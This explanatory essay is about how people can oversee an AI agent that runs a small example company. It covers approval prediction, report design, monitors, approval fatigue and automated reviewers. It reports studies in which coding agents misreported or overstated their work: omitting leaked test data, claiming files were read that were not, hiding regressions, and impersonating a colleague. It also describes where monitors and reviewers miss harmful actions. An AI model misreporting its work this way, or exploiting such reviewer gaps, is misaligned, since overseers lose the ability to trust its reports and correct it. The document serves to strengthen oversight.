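The company's principals can find out how well the AI predicts them before they give up a single approval. At present, they approve 13 plans a day. For each one, the AI can record the answer it expects, and the software can hide that prediction until the overseer has answered. (The company's numbers are invented, as before.)

The overall share of correct predictions can be misleading. If overseers refused only 3 percent of plans, an AI that always predicted "yes" would be right 97 percent of the time without having learned anything. Overseers should instead check how many of their refusals the AI predicts. Suppose they refuse 39 percent of plans, as Claude Code users do, or about five a day. If the AI correctly predicts 59 refusals in a row, which takes 12 days, they can be 95 percent confident that it misses fewer than one in twenty. To be equally confident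 that it misses fewer than one in a hundred, they need 299 in a row, which takes about two months.

After that, the AI could ask its overseers about the plans it is unsure of, say three a day, while the harness picks one of the other ten at random for them to review. Of the remaining nine, the AI carries out those it expects its overseers to approve and drops the rest. It still asks about every irreversible action.

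| Overseers' minutes a day | Every plan needs approval | AI predicts most answers |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible actions | 100 | 100 |
| Plans | 195 | 60 |
| Periodic reviews | 51 | 51 |
| Left over | 14 | 149 |

The AI goes from asking about every plan to asking about 31 percent of them, which saves the overseers more than two hours a day. They could spend an hour instead of 15 minutes on the randomly chosen plan, which would give the AI a more considered judgement to learn from.

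If the AI is wrong about one plan in twenty, it makes a mistake on its own roughly every other day, while the random question exposes one only once every 20 days. The periodic reviews will have to find most of the others. The principals can accept this because these plans are reversible, but they should go back to approving every plan if the random questions start to expose mistakes much more often. The random questions should also continue after a long run of correct predictions, because the principals' wishes can change. If they decide in March to prepare the company for sale, what the AI learned by February about which contracts they like may be out of date.

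## Giving overseers summaries they can judge from

Approvals, reviews and questions let overseers correct only the problems they can see. If the example company's AI leaves the reworded refund page out of its summary, none of the three principals will object to the change, however carefully they read the summary.

### Good results with bad causes

Christiano calls one version of this the informed oversight problem. An overseer has to evaluate an AI's work without knowing everything the AI knows about how it did the work. The standard example is plagiarism, where an AI asked to write an original story can copy an obscure one and earn the same praise. Even an overseer with excellent taste may not notice, because spotting the copy requires knowing the original.

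Suppose the example company's average customer rating rises from 4.1 to 4.6 out of 5. (The company's numbers are invented, here and below.) The AI may have answered customers faster, or it may have stopped sending the survey to people whose refunds it had turned down. The chart looks the same either way, so even a very capable overseer couldn't tell from it which had happened. With a list of who received the survey, the overseer could find out in minutes. If overseers see only the chart and praise the AI, they encourage whichever method is easier.

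Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, reproduced a documented case of this with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Codex had to choose the best version of a program that sorts items into categories. One version sorted 90 of 120 test items correctly, compared with 86 for the original, so Codex chose it and reported the gain. But that version had been trained on 80 extra examples, eight of which were altered copies of test items. Codex left this out of its report, and nobody could have worked it out from the score.

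### How often agents misreport their work

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared 435 reports from real coding sessions with the records of what the agents had done. In 37 percent of the reports, the agent made at least one claim that the record contradicted or didn't support. They also sorted 339 false or unsupported claims that agents had admitted to after being challenged by a user, and found that 69 percent overstated what the work had achieved.

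Many of these agents had done real work. One merged some changes, passed 225 tests and wrote "Done", but it had uploaded the result to the wrong place. Another reported that a repaired service was "deployed and healthy", but the health check had tested the old version, which was still running. A quick look at the evidence would probably have seemed to confirm both reports.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested whether agents admit to unfinished work. They gave 12 models five reviewing tasks, such as a security audit of a billing service, and asked them to report how they had scoped the review. All the files were short enough for the models to take in at once. A file counted as read if the agent had seen at least one line found only in that file.

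Even so, the agents left at least one file unread in 68 percent of 1,140 runs. The agent claimed to have read everything in 53 percent of these incomplete runs, didn't mention the unread files in 27 percent, and disclosed them in only 20 percent. The share of incomplete runs with a misleading report ranged from 59 percent for Claude Opus 5 to 96 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna, and more capable models within a family were no more honest. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58 percent of the defects planted in the files, compared with 32 percent for agents that had at least opened every file.

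Smyth and colleagues designed these tasks to be demanding, so the rates don't apply to all work. They suspect training rewards work that merely looks finished, but they didn't test this.

Agents overstate research results too. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, subtitled "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", Owen and Bye (2026) asked recent models to invent a training method as good as one published by human researchers that the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain.

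Agents' admissions of failure seem more reliable than their claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), a study of agents that build other agents, found nine final reports that contradicted the record, and all nine claimed completion. None of the 21 reports in which an agent admitted partial completion or failure contradicted the record. With only 21 cases, the true error rate for admissions could be as high as 13 percent. Even so, overseers with little time should probably spend most of it checking claims of success.

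All of this evidence comes from coding and research, where the record of an agent's actions is nearly complete. Nobody has comparable figures for an AI that negotiates with suppliers, and such an AI's claims would be harder to check.

### What a report needs to contain

A report should cover the AI's main decisions and the assumptions behind them. In the first of three studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people used a web agent to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, which only three people noticed. Nobody had told the agent where the family lived, so it assumed they lived outside Washington State, which affected the answer because residents can get different prices. Only two people noticed, one of them because they happened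 to be watching at the right moment.

The report should also state where the AI departed from its plan. In another of Sun and colleagues' cases, Codex was comparing two search methods on 24 problems when its usual way of running them failed, so it switched to a backup. The backup drew random numbers differently, which meant the comparison was no longer like for like. Codex reported the switch but not how it affected the comparison. The new method still won when Codex reran the test properly, but only the rerun could show that the switch had been harmless.

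The list of failures is the part of a summary that an AI has the most incentive to shorten. In *AgentSWE*, DeepSeek-V4-Flash was improving another agent over several rounds, and its report left out four tasks on which, by its own records, the version it delivered had got worse. A list of failures should also include what the AI looked for and couldn't find, and what it never checked.

A summary needs a separate entry for changes the agent made to the outside world, especially those that nobody can undo. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply. The account kept its new name, but a manager who read "waiting for Alex" would have had no reason to look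 further.

Finally, each important claim needs a link to evidence, along with the evidence's date and source. In one of Sun and colleagues' cases, Codex reported that a connection to an outside service had passed all four checks, but the checks had used a stored response and Codex had never contacted the service. A link to the request log would have shown that the claim was false, which an overseer could not have learned from the "4 of 4 passed" result.

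### Reviews before acting and before reporting

An AI that writes its report from memory at the end of the day will miss some of this. Sun and colleagues' procedure makes the agent stop and check at set moments.

| Review | When it happens | What the agent checks |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | After it reads a plan that it is about to carry out | Whether the plan leaves open a choice that could change the outcome |
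| Adjustment | Before it reports, if a tool failed, an important ambiguity came up or the approach changed | Whether the change calls for more tests, disclosure or the user's approval |
| Result | Before it reports, if it has carried out a plan, noted a limitation, made 10 tool calls or worked for 5 minutes | Whether the evidence supports the conclusion |

The agent has to open the evidence before it can record a verdict. In the last two reviews, it can't rely only on summaries, success messages or overall scores. If it finds an open choice that matters, it asks the user before doing any work that depends on the answer.

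In one test, Codex had to choose a setting for a program that detects certain cases. The plan included accuracy and recall (the share of true cases that the program finds) without ranking them. One setting raised accuracy from 70 to 80 percent but cut recall from 100 to 33 percent. Codex chose that setting without the reviews and explained its assumption afterwards, but when the reviews were used, it asked before choosing.

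Sun and colleagues ran five such cases, each once with the reviews and once without. Codex raised the important problem before delivering its work in all five with the reviews and in none without them. These results show that the procedure can work, but not how often, because the researchers picked the cases and ran each only once per condition. Codex was also reviewing its own work, which helps against carelessness but much less against an AI that is trying to hide something.

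They also tested models as separate monitors on 100 real coding sessions in which the user later objected to one of the agent's decisions. The monitor saw only the record up to that point and had to find the decision. Given the raw record, the eight models pointed to at least one correct piece of evidence in 34 to 55 percent of sessions. The range rose to 37 to 61 percent when software first grouped each request with the actions and responses that followed it.

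A monitor also wastes overseers' time if it flags harmless decisions. The next table shows results from a smaller test on 50 sessions with a decision the user should have heard about and 50 without one.

| Monitor | Needed flags, raw record | Needed flags, grouped record | Needless flags, raw record | Needless flags, grouped record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 90% | 94% | 88% | 84% |
| Kimi K3 | 50% | 58% | 40% | 30% |
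| GLM-5.3 | 46% | 54% | 36% | 16% |

Suppose three of the example company's 13 daily plans hide a choice that the overseers should hear about. Even with grouped records, Luna would flag about 11 of the 13 plans, which would give the overseers almost no information about which plans hide one. GLM-5.3 would flag about three, but only half of those flags would be right, and it would miss one or two of the hidden choices.

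Better access to evidence probably won't fix this by itself. Sun and colleagues examined the sessions in which three of the monitors had failed, and found that the monitor had access to all the relevant evidence every time.

### What better displays do for people

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried to help people find an agent's errors by changing the information they saw. In their second study, 12 people judged finished answers using three kinds of summary. They recognized 39 percent of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52 percent with text that cited its sources, and 65 percent with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each format came with different tasks, which may explain part of the gap. But the flowchart clearly misled people, who accepted wrong answers because the steps looked reasonable.

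The display in the third study marked whether the agent had met each requirement on the list and let participants click to see the relevant text or screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the original one. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers recognized | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
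| Average time to recognize a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The second row follows from the averages in the paper. The new display saved time, but people recognized the same number of wrong answers as before and were more confident about the ones they missed. The study is small, so it could have failed to detect a modest benefit.

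One likely reason for the false confidence is that the marks were based on the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, people saw a green check mark. Displaying a false report more clearly makes it more convincing, so a summary should distinguish what the AI claims from what a bank statement or a customer has confirmed.

People also need to know what evidence would expose a mistake. In *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 people each completed six short programming tasks with an agent. In two of the six, the agent's code had a hidden defect that passed the standard checks. Participants fixed only 28 of 71 defects. For 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence that the solution was right at 4 or 5 out of 5.

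In 65 of the 71 cases, they did more than the required check, but in 23 of those the extra check was generic, such as rerunning the example provided. In 35 cases they produced evidence that could reveal the defect, and in 30 of those they recognized what it meant. In one task, the code added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed this, because the balance should have been zero, but every test without a refund would have passed.

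Between the two halves of the study, participants saw which of their first three solutions had failed. They fixed 51 percent of hidden defects in the second half, up from 28 percent in the first. They checked no more often, but more of their checks were relevant. Practice may account for some of the improvement. The tasks also varied in difficulty, with success rates from 8 to 75 percent, so the overall figures are weak evidence about other kinds of work.

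An AI can provide part of what these participants lacked by stating in its report what result would prove a claim wrong. For example, if the company's AI reports that a new refund page is clearer, it should add that a fall in completed refund requests would suggest the opposite.

### Checking the report

A second model can check the report against the record. Yang and colleagues built such a checker from GPT-6 Astra and a list of the kinds of misstatement they had found. It caught 87 percent of the false or unsupported claims, and 91 percent of the claims it flagged were in fact false or unsupported. The same model caught 60 percent when they just asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims, so a checker evidently needs to be told what to look for.

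Their figures imply that about one in five of the claims they tested was false or unsupported. If the example company's daily summary contains 30 claims and the same rate applies, about six are wrong. The checker would catch five of them, so nearly one wrong claim a day would still reach the overseers. It would take little human time and raise a false alarm every other day.

But this checker tests only what the agent has written. If the agent leaves the refund page out of its summary, there is no false claim to catch, and the monitors that look for unreported decisions are much less reliable.

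The second model could also write the report, which would keep the first AI from choosing what to include. It would have to work from the raw record, not from what the first AI tells it. When Smyth and colleagues required agents to hand parts of a review to subagents and combine the findings, more reviews covered every file. But of the runs that remained incomplete, 83 to 100 percent, depending on the model, still ended with a report that didn't disclose the gap.

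Overseers can look for both kinds of error by checking the summary against the record at random points, much as financial auditors do. They can look in the record for evidence of a claim in the summary, which exposes false statements, or look in the summary for an action in the record, which exposes omissions. Software should choose what to check after the AI has finished the summary. The record also has to come from a source that the AI can't edit. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation that found agents had faked entries in their own transcripts.

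Questioning the overseers on the report is the weakest of these remedies by itself, because it has the same flaw as Schulman's quiz when the AI's account is false.

### One day's summary for the example company

The principals could ask for a summary like this one, with any open question at the top.

| Part of the summary | Entry | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption to confirm | The instruction to clear old stock set no lowest price. The AI assumed 30 percent off. | Monday's instruction, price list |
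| Cannot be undone | Five actions, all approved beforehand. The largest was an $18,000 payment for printed boxes. | Bank statement, approval log |
| Main decision | Move 40 percent of deliveries to a cheaper carrier. This saves $900 a week, but late parcels above 3 percent would cancel the saving. | Both carriers' quotes; no delivery data yet |
| Departure from plan | The plan called for samples from three suppliers. One didn't reply, so the AI compared two. | Emails |
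| Failure | The refund form rejected foreign postcodes for six hours. The AI has written to 29 of the 41 customers affected. | Server log |
| Not checked | Whether 31 of yesterday's 140 parcels arrived | Carrier's records |
| Unexplained change | Refund requests fell from 12 to 7 per 1,000 orders this week. | Refund database |

The harness should fill in the last column with links to the original documents, so that the AI can't substitute its own description of them. If each of the three overseers spends ten minutes reading the summary, and together they trace three claims and three actions at ten minutes each, the work takes 90 minutes of their combined time a day. They have 149 minutes left once the AI predicts most of their answers, but only 14 if they still approve every plan.

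An overseer who reads the last row alongside the failure may wonder whether a form that was broken for six hours can explain a week-long fall. The overseer should next open the edit history of the refund page.

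## Keeping approval from becoming automatic

Even the best summary doesn't help an overseer who has stopped reading closely. People who approve many similar requests in a row tend to pay less attention to each one, a problem researchers call *approval fatigue*. If the example company's principals add another approval step after every scare, they may have less control, because the new requests draw attention away from the dangerous ones.

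### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Before making auto mode the default in Claude Code, Anthropic tested how well people review the permission prompts that auto mode replaces. A research vendor ran coding sessions with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew the vendor was evaluating them but not which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor changed the text of one prompt to show a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it, without ever running the command.

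The testers refused 143 of these commands, a *catch rate* (the share of harmful proposals that a reviewer refuses) of 13.6 percent. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Testers refused about 17 percent of the commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent of those after 50 or more prompts. The automated reviewer did equally well regardless of session length.

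Anthropic also gives the number of commands on which the two disagreed, from which the rest of this table follows.

| | Automated reviewer blocked it | Automated reviewer allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Testers also missed most of the commands that the automated reviewer missed. They refused only 6 of those 116 commands, so using both together would have raised the catch rate from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

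The experiment can't show how well the principals of a real company would do. The testers worked in a test environment on code that wasn't theirs, and approving a bad command had no consequences for them. Each tester met only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17 to 5 percent compares different people. Those who had already answered 50 prompts may have clicked fastest from the start. A catch rate also means little without a false alarm rate, which Anthropic doesn't give for either side, since a reviewer that blocked everything would score 100 percent. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and the result favored it. Still, these problems can't easily explain a gap of 75 percentage points.

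Fatigue explains only a small part of that gap. Even early in a session, testers approved five out of six dangerous commands, so shorter sessions alone would have helped only a little.

### Real sessions and experienced users

Anthropic also examined real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. A model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode.

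This comparison is much weaker evidence than the experiment. Users choose their own mode, and people with riskier work may prefer to approve actions by hand. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety system flags more harmless sessions in auto mode, that mode's percentage falls even though users are no safer.

A command can have "manual approval" even if nobody read it. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that allowed any command, or practically any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks switched off. People who get too many approval requests often turn them all off, so requiring many approvals instead of a few may result in none.

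Users' habits also change with experience, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). People with fewer than 50 sessions behind them let Claude Code run with full automatic approval about 20 percent of the time. By 750 sessions, they did so more than 40 percent of the time. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 percent of its turns, compared with 5 percent for new users. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.)

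Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, from approving every step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. It argues against rules requiring approval of every action. It also admits that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks, and that the default settings at the time pushed new users toward approving by hand. People who reach 750 sessions are also a selected group, since those who had bad experiences have probably left.

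Whether these users have gained or lost control depends partly on why they interrupt Claude. The most common reason, at 32 percent, was to give Claude missing technical context or a correction. Another 17 percent of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. These interruptions seem to steer Claude, probably better than repeatedly clicking "approve" would. But none of the common reasons was to prevent a dangerous action, so the study offers little evidence about control over rare, serious harm.

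Interrupting also requires someone to be watching, and it works only if the action is unfinished or reversible. A programmer can follow a typical turn, which lasts about 45 seconds, and undo a bad edit. The example company's AI acts too fast for anyone to follow every step, and a payment goes through before anyone could stop it, so interruptions can't replace approval of irreversible actions.

### Why people miss rare dangers

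Even a fresh reviewer might miss a dangerous request among hundreds of safe ones, because people are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. Psychologists call this the *prevalence effect*. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and two co-authors asked people to look for tools among other everyday objects in an artificial baggage-screening task. Participants missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the bags contained one, 16 percent when one bag in ten did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did.

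Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) describes an experiment that added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's radiologists over nine months, slowly enough that only about 1 percent of all cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers. Later, six of them read the same 100 cases in a single session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed only 12 percent. The setting also differed, since the radiologists knew that the second session was a study, but people would normally be expected to try harder with what they believe are real patients.

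Psychologists separate two possible causes of such misses: a person may be bad at telling harmful cases from harmless ones, or may demand too much evidence before raising an alarm. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets didn't reliably change. Professionals and novices didn't reliably differ. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so the true effect may be weaker than the average.

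A simple model shows why people might do this. Suppose an overseer gets an impression of how suspicious each request is. For harmless requests, these impressions follow a bell curve centered on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. For harmful ones, the curve has the same width but is centered on 2. If a share p of requests is harmful, the overseer minimizes the average loss by refusing every request above the threshold

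t = 1 + ½ ln[((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a wrong refusal / cost of a miss)]

The table gives three examples.

| Harmful share of requests | Cost of a miss | Best threshold | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Same as a wrong refusal | 1.0 | 84% | 16% |
| 1% | Same as a wrong refusal | 3.3 | 10% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 99 times a wrong refusal | 1.0 | 84% | 16% |

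The overseer is equally perceptive in all three cases. When harm is rare and both mistakes are equally bad, the best policy is to approve almost everything, and the overseer catches only 10 percent of harmful requests. Anthropic's testers were in roughly this position, because missing a harmful command was no worse for them than wrongly refusing a harmless one. The principals of a company are in the third position if a bad contract costs them 99 times as much as delaying a good one. They should then be as suspicious as if half the requests were harmful, but a long run of harmless ones will make that difficult. It would also be expensive, because they would refuse 16 percent of the harmless requests.

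Approval may become automatic more through boredom than through any calculation. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people each search 1,420 screens for a letter T among Ls. After a quarter of the screens, they asked whether the person had been thinking about the task. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the prevalence effect, which is the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare. If that holds for approvals, shorter sessions and more interesting work will help overseers more than reminders of how much harm a mistake could do.

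An uncommon *kind* of danger is especially easy to miss. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. People also overlook things they aren't looking for. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, recalls an experiment in which 24 radiologists looked for small signs of lung cancer in a chest scan that had a picture of a gorilla added to it. Only four reported the gorilla. An overseer who checks every contract for overpayment could similarly miss a clause that makes it hard for customers to leave.

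All of these experiments used images, and judging a contract takes reasoning that spotting a T does not, so their percentages won't carry over to approvals. The effect will probably be in the same direction, because an overseer who has approved 200 good requests has good reason to expect another good one.

### Trust in the machine and loss of skill

An approval request also usually comes with the AI's recommendation. People tend to accept suggestions from a system that is usually right, which psychologists call *automation bias*. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots followed faulty prompts from an automated system or failed to act on problems it had missed. They made errors about 55 percent of the time, even though they had the information they needed to check the system.

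*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the damage builds up over years, because "oversight degrades the overseer". People keep their judgement by doing the work. When an AI does the work and they only approve it, they get less practice and gradually become worse at noticing its mistakes. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an irony of automation, in which a better machine leaves its operator less prepared for the rare moment when it fails. In the World Economic Forum's example, a lawyer who has reviewed AI-drafted contracts for two years may no longer notice a strategic omission.

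Nobody has yet measured how quickly this happens to people who oversee agents. Mitchell and colleagues rely on studies of other kinds of automation, developers' accounts of their experience, and early evidence from the brain activity of people writing essays with AI. They respond to the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by arguing that agents ask people to authorize actions in a plan already under way, whereas search engines only return results to evaluate, and that agents are changing too fast for people to adapt in time. This makes adaptation look harder, though not impossible. Regular practice without the AI takes little enough effort to be worthwhile even if the loss of skill turns out to be modest.

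### Attention as a budget

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) treats an overseer's attention as a budget that every request draws on. Turan imagines two guards, programs that decide which of an AI's actions need a person's approval. One requests approval five times a day and the other 500 times. The second guard's reviewer may be clicking "approve" without reading by the time the dangerous request arrives, even though most people would call that guard safer.

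In Turan's model, a reviewer who has reached request number ℓ catches a dangerous action with probability

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where C is the number of requests the reviewer can handle before getting tired. If C is 25, the reviewer catches everything up to the 25th request, half of the dangerous actions at the 50th, and only 20 percent from the 65th onward.

Turan applied this formula to 125 coding actions, which a language model and some fixed rules had scored for risk. The best policy is for the guard to send the reviewer an intermediate number of actions. If it sends too few, it lets dangerous ones through itself, and if it sends too many, the reviewer gets tired and lets them through.

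| Reviewer's capacity (C) | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that get through | If the guard sends everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

No people took part, and Turan says that the result follows from the assumption about fatigue. About two-thirds of the 125 actions needed a person's approval or had to be blocked, a far higher share than in ordinary work. The model's reviewer also starts out perfect, whereas Anthropic's testers caught about 17 percent at their best. The table is therefore not a basis for deciding what share of actions to send to a reviewer.

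The formula is still useful for seeing how well a guard must choose its requests before asking less often is safer. With a capacity of 25, a reviewer who gets 500 requests has a 27 percent chance of catching a dangerous one placed at random among them. A reviewer who gets five will certainly catch it if it is one of the five. So a guard that asks five times is safer only if it includes the dangerous action more than 27 percent of the time. Picking five of the 500 at random would include it 1 percent of the time.

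The order of requests also matters, because in this model a request can hurt the review only of later requests. If the company's overseers see the riskiest requests first each morning, reviewing extra routine ones at the end does no harm and may catch a problem.

### Making each request count

The most useful change is to stop asking for approval when the answer is nearly always yes. The company can replace many such requests with fixed limits or with the AI's tested predictions of its overseers' answers. A short list of actions should still always wait for a person. The list can be short because few actions are irreversible. Claude classified nearly a million actions that agents took through Anthropic's programming interface and judged only 0.8 percent to be irreversible. Claude Code has a similar list of "hard denies", such as sending secrets outside the company, that its automated reviewer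 never approves. A user who wants such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

The example company's list could contain its five daily irreversible actions, the first payment to any new bank account, and any change to the approval rules themselves. If nobody answers a request on the list, it should be treated as denied, so that actions aren't approved just because the overseers are busy.

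The remaining requests should vary. An overseer who sees twenty refunds in a row may start approving them without thinking, which is less likely if a contract is followed by a complaint and then a price change. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating people between tasks, enforcing breaks, and grouping related actions so that an overseer can judge them together. They also suggest that overseers write down their own view before seeing the AI's recommendation, or say what evidence would change their mind. This takes longer, and there is early evidence that people dislike systems that make them rely less on the AI.

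Simply slowing people down is less promising. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier attempts that failed to reduce the prevalence effect, including making people wait before they answered and showing them which parts of an image they hadn't looked at. A countdown on the "approve" button may therefore annoy overseers without helping much. Becker and colleagues did reduce misses by planting known targets among the real cases, but mostly for targets that resembled the planted ones.

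### An automated reviewer as the first filter

The company could also have a second model check every consequential action before it reaches an overseer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one such reviewer. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, and edits inside the project, which the user can reverse, go ahead without a check. For everything else, a quick filter either allows the action or flags it, leaning toward blocking. If the filter flags the action, the model reviews it again, this time reasoning step by step.

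The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its actions. The agent therefore can't persuade the reviewer by claiming, for example, that the user already approved an action. When the reviewer blocks something, the agent learns why and looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to step in.

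Anthropic tested an early version on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents and on 52 agent actions that went beyond what the user wanted.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Unwanted actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but lets more unwanted actions through. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for the two stages combined could be from about 9 to 30 percent. Cursor, which makes a competing coding tool, has a reviewer that blocks about 4 percent of the actions it checks. Only about 7 percent of chats that use the reviewer lead to an interruption, because the agent can often find another way after a block.

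In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who said "clean up" a set of changes hadn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. The main reason to have human overseers is to judge whether somebody wants an action, and the reviewer was worse at this than at noticing what the action would do.

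### Depending on another AI

The principals would now be relying on one AI to check another, which looks like the problem they started with. If both models come from the same developer, they may also miss the same errors. When Anthropic published the figures in the table, its reviewer was a Claude model checking other Claude models.

The AI reviewer has an easier job than the AI it checks, because it only has to say yes or no. It also doesn't need access to the company's money or customers. People can test it overnight on thousands of cases with known answers, which they couldn't do with a human overseer, and they can read and change the rules it applies. These are good reasons to trust it more than the AI that runs the company, though they don't prove that its judgement is sound.

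The objection is much stronger for the AI's objectives than for single dangerous actions. A reviewer that checks actions one at a time looks for things like deleted data and unauthorized payments, and would probably let through the reworded refund page and other small changes like it. A perfect score on dangerous commands would be no evidence that the reviewer catches such changes. Someone who knows the company's purpose still has to look at where the small changes are leading.

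The principals can limit their dependence on the reviewer by letting it block actions or pass them to an overseer, but never approve anything on the short list. If the reviewer fails completely, the company is no worse off than it would be without one, as long as the overseers haven't relaxed. But they probably will, because a good filter makes harm even rarer among the actions it passes to them.

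### How the company should spend its 36 judgements

Suppose two of the company's 200 consequential actions each day are harmful, and an overseer who spends ten minutes on a harmful action refuses it 80 percent of the time. The company's numbers are invented. The table uses the 13.6 percent from Anthropic's experiment for hurried approvals, and the 17 percent of misses and 0.4 percent of false alarms for the automated reviewer. These three rates come from coding, so the results are only a rough guide.

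| How the overseers spend six hours a day | Harmful actions stopped, out of 2 |
|---|---|
| Approve or refuse all 200 in under two minutes each | 0.27 |
| Judge 36 at random for ten minutes each | 0.29 |
| Judge everything the automated reviewer flags, then others at random | 1.37 |
| Let every block by the automated reviewer stand, and judge 36 others at random | 1.71 |

Overseers do about equally badly whether they hurry through every request or carefully judge a random few. If they review every request, each faces 67 a day, and Anthropic's testers caught almost nothing after 50. If they judge a random few, each has only 12 a day, but 82 percent of the harmful actions never reach an overseer. The automated reviewer makes by far the largest difference.

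The last two rows differ because overseers who can overturn a block sometimes release a harmful action. If every block stands, the company loses less than one harmless action a day, and the AI can often do the same thing another way. So blocks should normally stand, and an overseer should have to give a written reason to overturn one.

The overseers should still read the actions that the reviewer blocks. There are about 2.5 a day, and about two-thirds of them are harmful, so people reading them have little reason to expect the next one to be safe. The blocked actions are also the best evidence of what the AI is trying to do. Only about one in 580 of the actions the reviewer allows is harmful, which is roughly as rare as the items that players of the game usually missed. The overseers will probably learn more from the allowed actions by looking for patterns than by judging them one at a time.

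The overseers have time for this once the AI predicts most of their answers. Irreversible actions, plans, periodic reviews and the daily summary take 301 of their 360 minutes, and reading the blocked proposals takes another 25. That leaves 34 minutes a day, or about 80 minutes a week for each overseer. They could use it to keep in practice, for example by drafting a supplier contract without the AI and then comparing it with the AI's version.

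## Choosing how many overseers there are and how their answers combine

The example company's three overseers have 34 minutes a day to spare, so they don't need a fourth to share the work. But a second person might catch a bad contract that the first one missed. Three people with sole control of a powerful AI can also be deceived or threatened, or can misuse it themselves. These problems call for different numbers of overseers, and a way of combining answers that helps with one problem can make another worse.

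### How many agents one person can handle

Three overseers are enough only because the AI groups its actions into plans and predicts most of the overseers' answers. Judging all 200 consequential actions separately would take 17 people working two hours a day each. Five people could do it working eight-hour days, but each would have to make 40 careful judgements a day and would probably lose concentration long before the last one.

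Robotics researchers have a similar problem when they ask how many robots one person can run. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start from two quantities. *Neglect time* (NT) is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after the person turns away, and *interaction effort* (IE) is roughly the time it takes to get the robot going again. Together they give the *fan-out*, the number of robots one person can operate at once:

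fan-out = (NT + IE) / IE

If an agent works alone for 45 minutes and then needs five minutes of help, its fan-out is 50/5, or ten. The person helps each agent in turn and gets back to the first one just as it needs help again.

Real agents don't take turns stopping for help. If the working and helping times vary randomly around these averages, standard queueing formulas show that an agent waits about ten minutes on average for the person, and that an average of only 7.5 of the ten agents are working, instead of nine. With five agents the wait falls below three minutes, but the person has nothing to do about half the time. An overseer who is never idle therefore has agents waiting, which is a reason to hurry.

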